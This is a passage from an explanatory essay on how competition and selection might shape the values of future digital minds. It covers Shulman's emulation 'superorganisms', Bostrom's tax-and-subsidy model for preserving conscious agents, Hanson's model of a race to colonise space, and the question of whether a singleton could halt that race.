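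To guard against shared errors, Finnveden and colleagues propose presenting the evidence to different copies in different orders and checking whether a less informed copy would reject the conclusion. An institution that still feared drift could avoid troublesome arguments, or even stop philosophical and technological progress. That might keep its values stable, but would also prevent it from discovering that they were wrong. Bostrom thinks a society that banned all experiments and reorganisation would be undesirable in itself. A less extreme institution could protect a few rules, such as democratic voting, and let everything else change.

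Finnveden and colleagues are more confident that information could be stored than that drift could be prevented. They claim only that such stability is feasible and do not say how likely it is. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Karnofsky lists lock-in among the weakest parts of his argument for the importance of this century and calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

Exact copying also preserves whatever values exist at the start, including those of fitness-maximisers. Bostrom sees no way to remove such people from the population that is both practical and ethical. Finnveden and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming an institution with unchallenged military and economic power. It could stop others from building dangerous weapons, founding a rival institution or leaving for space without permission. Preventing drift inside the institution therefore stops selection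 outside it only if the institution also controls its competitors.

### Removing competition

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argues that competition itself might produce agents able to stop or steer selection. He imagines "superorganisms", groups of brain emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

A superorganism could get more work from the same computing power because its members, unlike self-concerned emulations, wouldn't object to being deleted. Suppose an emulation, like a person, sleeps for eight hours a day, works at full speed for two and works at half speed for fourteen. It does the equivalent of nine hours of full-speed work. If its owner saves its state at its best, then repeatedly runs a copy from that state for a short task and deletes the copy, the same hardware can do nearly 24 hours of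 full-speed work a day, or about 2.7 times as much.

The group could also try different ways of teaching on thousands of copies, keep the best pupils as models for the next generation and delete the rest. Shulman expects that in a market where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let superorganisms take over.

Some people already hold views that would make this easier. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. This suggests that people differ in ways selection could act on, though accepting that view isn't the same as accepting deletion while other copies live on. Shulman's talk *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010) extended the argument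 to other kinds of intelligent programs.

Superorganisms don't end selection by themselves, because the groups still compete even when their members stop competing with one another. Shulman gives the example of two powers with weapons of mass destruction, where whoever strikes first wins but loses 90 per cent of its own members. Self-concerned individuals would regard this as a disaster, but a superorganism might accept it because it could replace its members from saved copies.

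However, superorganisms could make agreements easier to enforce. Two superorganisms that distrusted each other could send joint inspection teams, made up of copies from both sides, into both territories. Any member could raise the alarm about a violation. The teams would be allowed to send only short public messages, and regularly resetting them to a saved state would stop them from carrying away military secrets. With enough such treaties, separate superorganisms could form a singleton.

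Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that shared values would extend so far. Teams and firms often achieve strong loyalty, but nations achieve much less, and parts of a large system that adapt to different conditions may develop different values. If all workers are short-lived copies of one emulation, the group also loses much of what specialists would have learned, because there may be no known way to merge their minds. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits at a lower cost. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that the copy will stop running when it can no longer pay for its hardware.

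Hanson's evidence from firms and nations is a good reason to doubt that efficiency will cause one set of values to spread worldwide. It is weaker against the proposal for joint inspections, because powers with different values can enforce a treaty if they have inspectors they trust, and Shulman's method needs shared values only among the copies that each side supplies.

The main danger of central control is that the wrong group may get it. A government could staff its army and police with identical, loyal copies, with as many observers as citizens. Shulman notes that this could protect a liberal democracy or produce a permanent dictatorship. He concludes that superorganisms reduce the risk from uncontrolled competition but increase the risk of a singleton with bad values. Bostrom (2006) likewise says in *What is a singleton?* that singletons can be good, bad or neutral.

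### Changing what is rewarded

Bostrom prefers to let different kinds of agents compete but to change what makes them succeed. In his scenario, renting out mental functions is often the most efficient way to work, so banning it would be costly. He suggests taxing it instead and subsidising eudaemonic agents.

The earlier model shows how this could work. Suppose a government takes a fraction τ of the maximisers' growth and shares it among eudaemonic agents in proportion to their resources. If eudaemonic agents hold a share x of all resources, their growth rate rises by τg(1 − x)/x. Dividing everything by g, the two kinds grow equally fast when

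1 − τ = 1 − s + τ(1 − x)/x, which gives x = τ/s.

If eudaemonic agents spend ten per cent and the tax is five per cent, they settle at half of all resources. If their share falls to a quarter, each unit of their resources is subsidised by three times as many taxed resources as before, so they grow faster than the maximisers and recover. If their share rises to three quarters, the subsidy is spread more thinly and they grow more slowly than the maximisers. Under the tax, a type of agent does better when it is rare, as the adding and sorting programs did because they drew on separate resources.

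The whole society now grows at 95 per cent of the rate of a rival made up entirely of maximisers. If the rival grows by a factor of 10^20, the society grows by 10^19 and ends up a tenth as large. This disadvantage is Bostrom's reason for wanting a singleton. Local coordination is still worth something, provided that the rival doesn't conquer the society. With a tax of one per cent, eudaemonic agents would hold only a tenth of the society's resources, but the society would end up 63 per cent as large as its rival. The eudaemonic agents would then have 6.3 per cent as much as the rival, compared with 5 per cent under the higher tax.

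Any such policy also needs a test for which agents are eudaemonic. Agents that pass the test using the fewest resources will gain the most from the subsidy, whether or not they are conscious or enjoy anything. This is the problem of a score that differs from the intended trait, and it is harder here because nobody may be able to check consciousness directly.

Rules on copying avoid this difficulty because they don't require a judgment about anyone's inner life. A law could require every parent to give each copy enough property to live on for a long time. This would slow the growth of a population that otherwise copied itself without limit, and stop parents from making destitute copies. Hanson's contracts wouldn't guarantee this much property, since a copy may agree to start with very little. If people differ in how harsh a deal they accept, those who accept the harshest deals may leave the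 most copies.

Bostrom also doubts, for three reasons, that people could protect what they value by spending their own money. First, powerful maximisers might take property by force or by influencing governments. Second, eudaemonic agents might lose their values, or have offspring who don't share them, faster than other agents adopted those values. Third, the survival of eudaemonic life benefits everyone who cares about it, whoever pays. If a contribution of 10 units brings a benefit of 0.001 units to each of a million people, it is worth 1,000 units in total, but the person who pays gets back only 0.001.

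Such a policy doesn't have to eliminate maximisers. Property-owning robots without feelings could be welcome if they increased total wealth enough for eudaemonic agents to have more, even with a smaller share of it.

### Hanson's race to the stars

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson examined how uncontrolled competition would shape the settlement of space. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there and then launch seeds toward other oases. Whoever arrives first owns the oasis, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one. Colonists differ in their values, and settlement continues long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

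Let N be the number of seeds that a colony launches and A the number it must launch for one to survive the journey. At the front, where every oasis is free, each colony leaves

G = N/A

new colonies. Suppose a colony could launch 1,000 seeds after a century and one in 100 would survive, so that G is 10. Colonists who left much earlier with only 100 seeds would still replace themselves, and they would get ahead of the others. As long as G is above 1, colonists can trade some of their growth for speed, so selection pushes the front toward G = 1. There the fastest colonists use everything they can spare to move forward, and on average only one seed from each colony succeeds.

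A probe needs about 3.5 times as much energy to travel at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light as at 99 per cent, for a gain of less than one per cent in speed. That gain may still decide who owns the next star, but no rival can travel faster than light. A probe travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light reaches a star 1,000 light-years away in about 1,010 years, so with a head start of eleven years it will arrive first, however much energy its rival uses.

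Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks. Colonists at the front have no use for resources that take a long time to exploit, and those left behind hurry after the front if they keep their ancestors' values. He also says that later, slower waves of colonists with other values could use what the first wave ignored. A wave travelling at 79 per cent of the first one's speed would reach about half the volume. So even in his model, a race could leave something for others, though the best resources would be gone.

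The amount of selection also depends on how far each seed travels. *Space races* points out that short journeys in Hanson's model produce many generations, while long-range settlement needs only a few. Crossing a billion light-years takes 100 million generations in steps of ten light-years, but only 100 in steps of ten million. If each generation has a one in a million chance of changing its values, the expected number of changes is 100 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. In the second case, selection would have almost no variation to act on except the differences that existed at the start.

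### Whether competition will continue, and whether that would be bad

Hanson (2008) says that how our descendants treat the space frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. In biology, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a group, but there has been little coordination on larger scales. This history, together with Hanson's doubts about shared values, makes continued competition seem a reasonable starting assumption. It doesn't prove that competition will continue, because our descendants may be able to coordinate in ways that animals could not, such as by signing treaties or inspecting each other's minds.

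Recent history may make competition look weaker than it will be. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though he thinks this makes them less competitive. Such choices can last when people live far above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for selection to spread the best practices for any one stage of technology. If growth and invention eventually stop, selection would have much more time to act.

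Assadi doesn't assume that an evolutionary future would be bad, and he uses the spread of farming as a historical example. Farming supported more people on the same land, so farmers tended to win fights with hunter-gatherers, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed. Most people at the time probably wouldn't have chosen it. But farming also made cities, writing and modern medicine possible, and many people now would be reluctant to undo it. So competition can make life worse for thousands of years and still lead to something that later people value. But those later people are products of the process, so their approval is weak evidence that earlier people would have agreed.

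Continued competition would therefore be least worrying if it left conscious agents who could judge the result and change course. Bostrom's first scenario would leave no such agents, and even if some survived, settling space could make changing course harder. Shulman expects coordination to become infeasible once competitors have dispersed, and Bostrom suggests that a singleton could delay wide settlement until it could keep its colonies loyal. But a delay would also require control over everyone who might leave early, which raises concerns about who would have that control.
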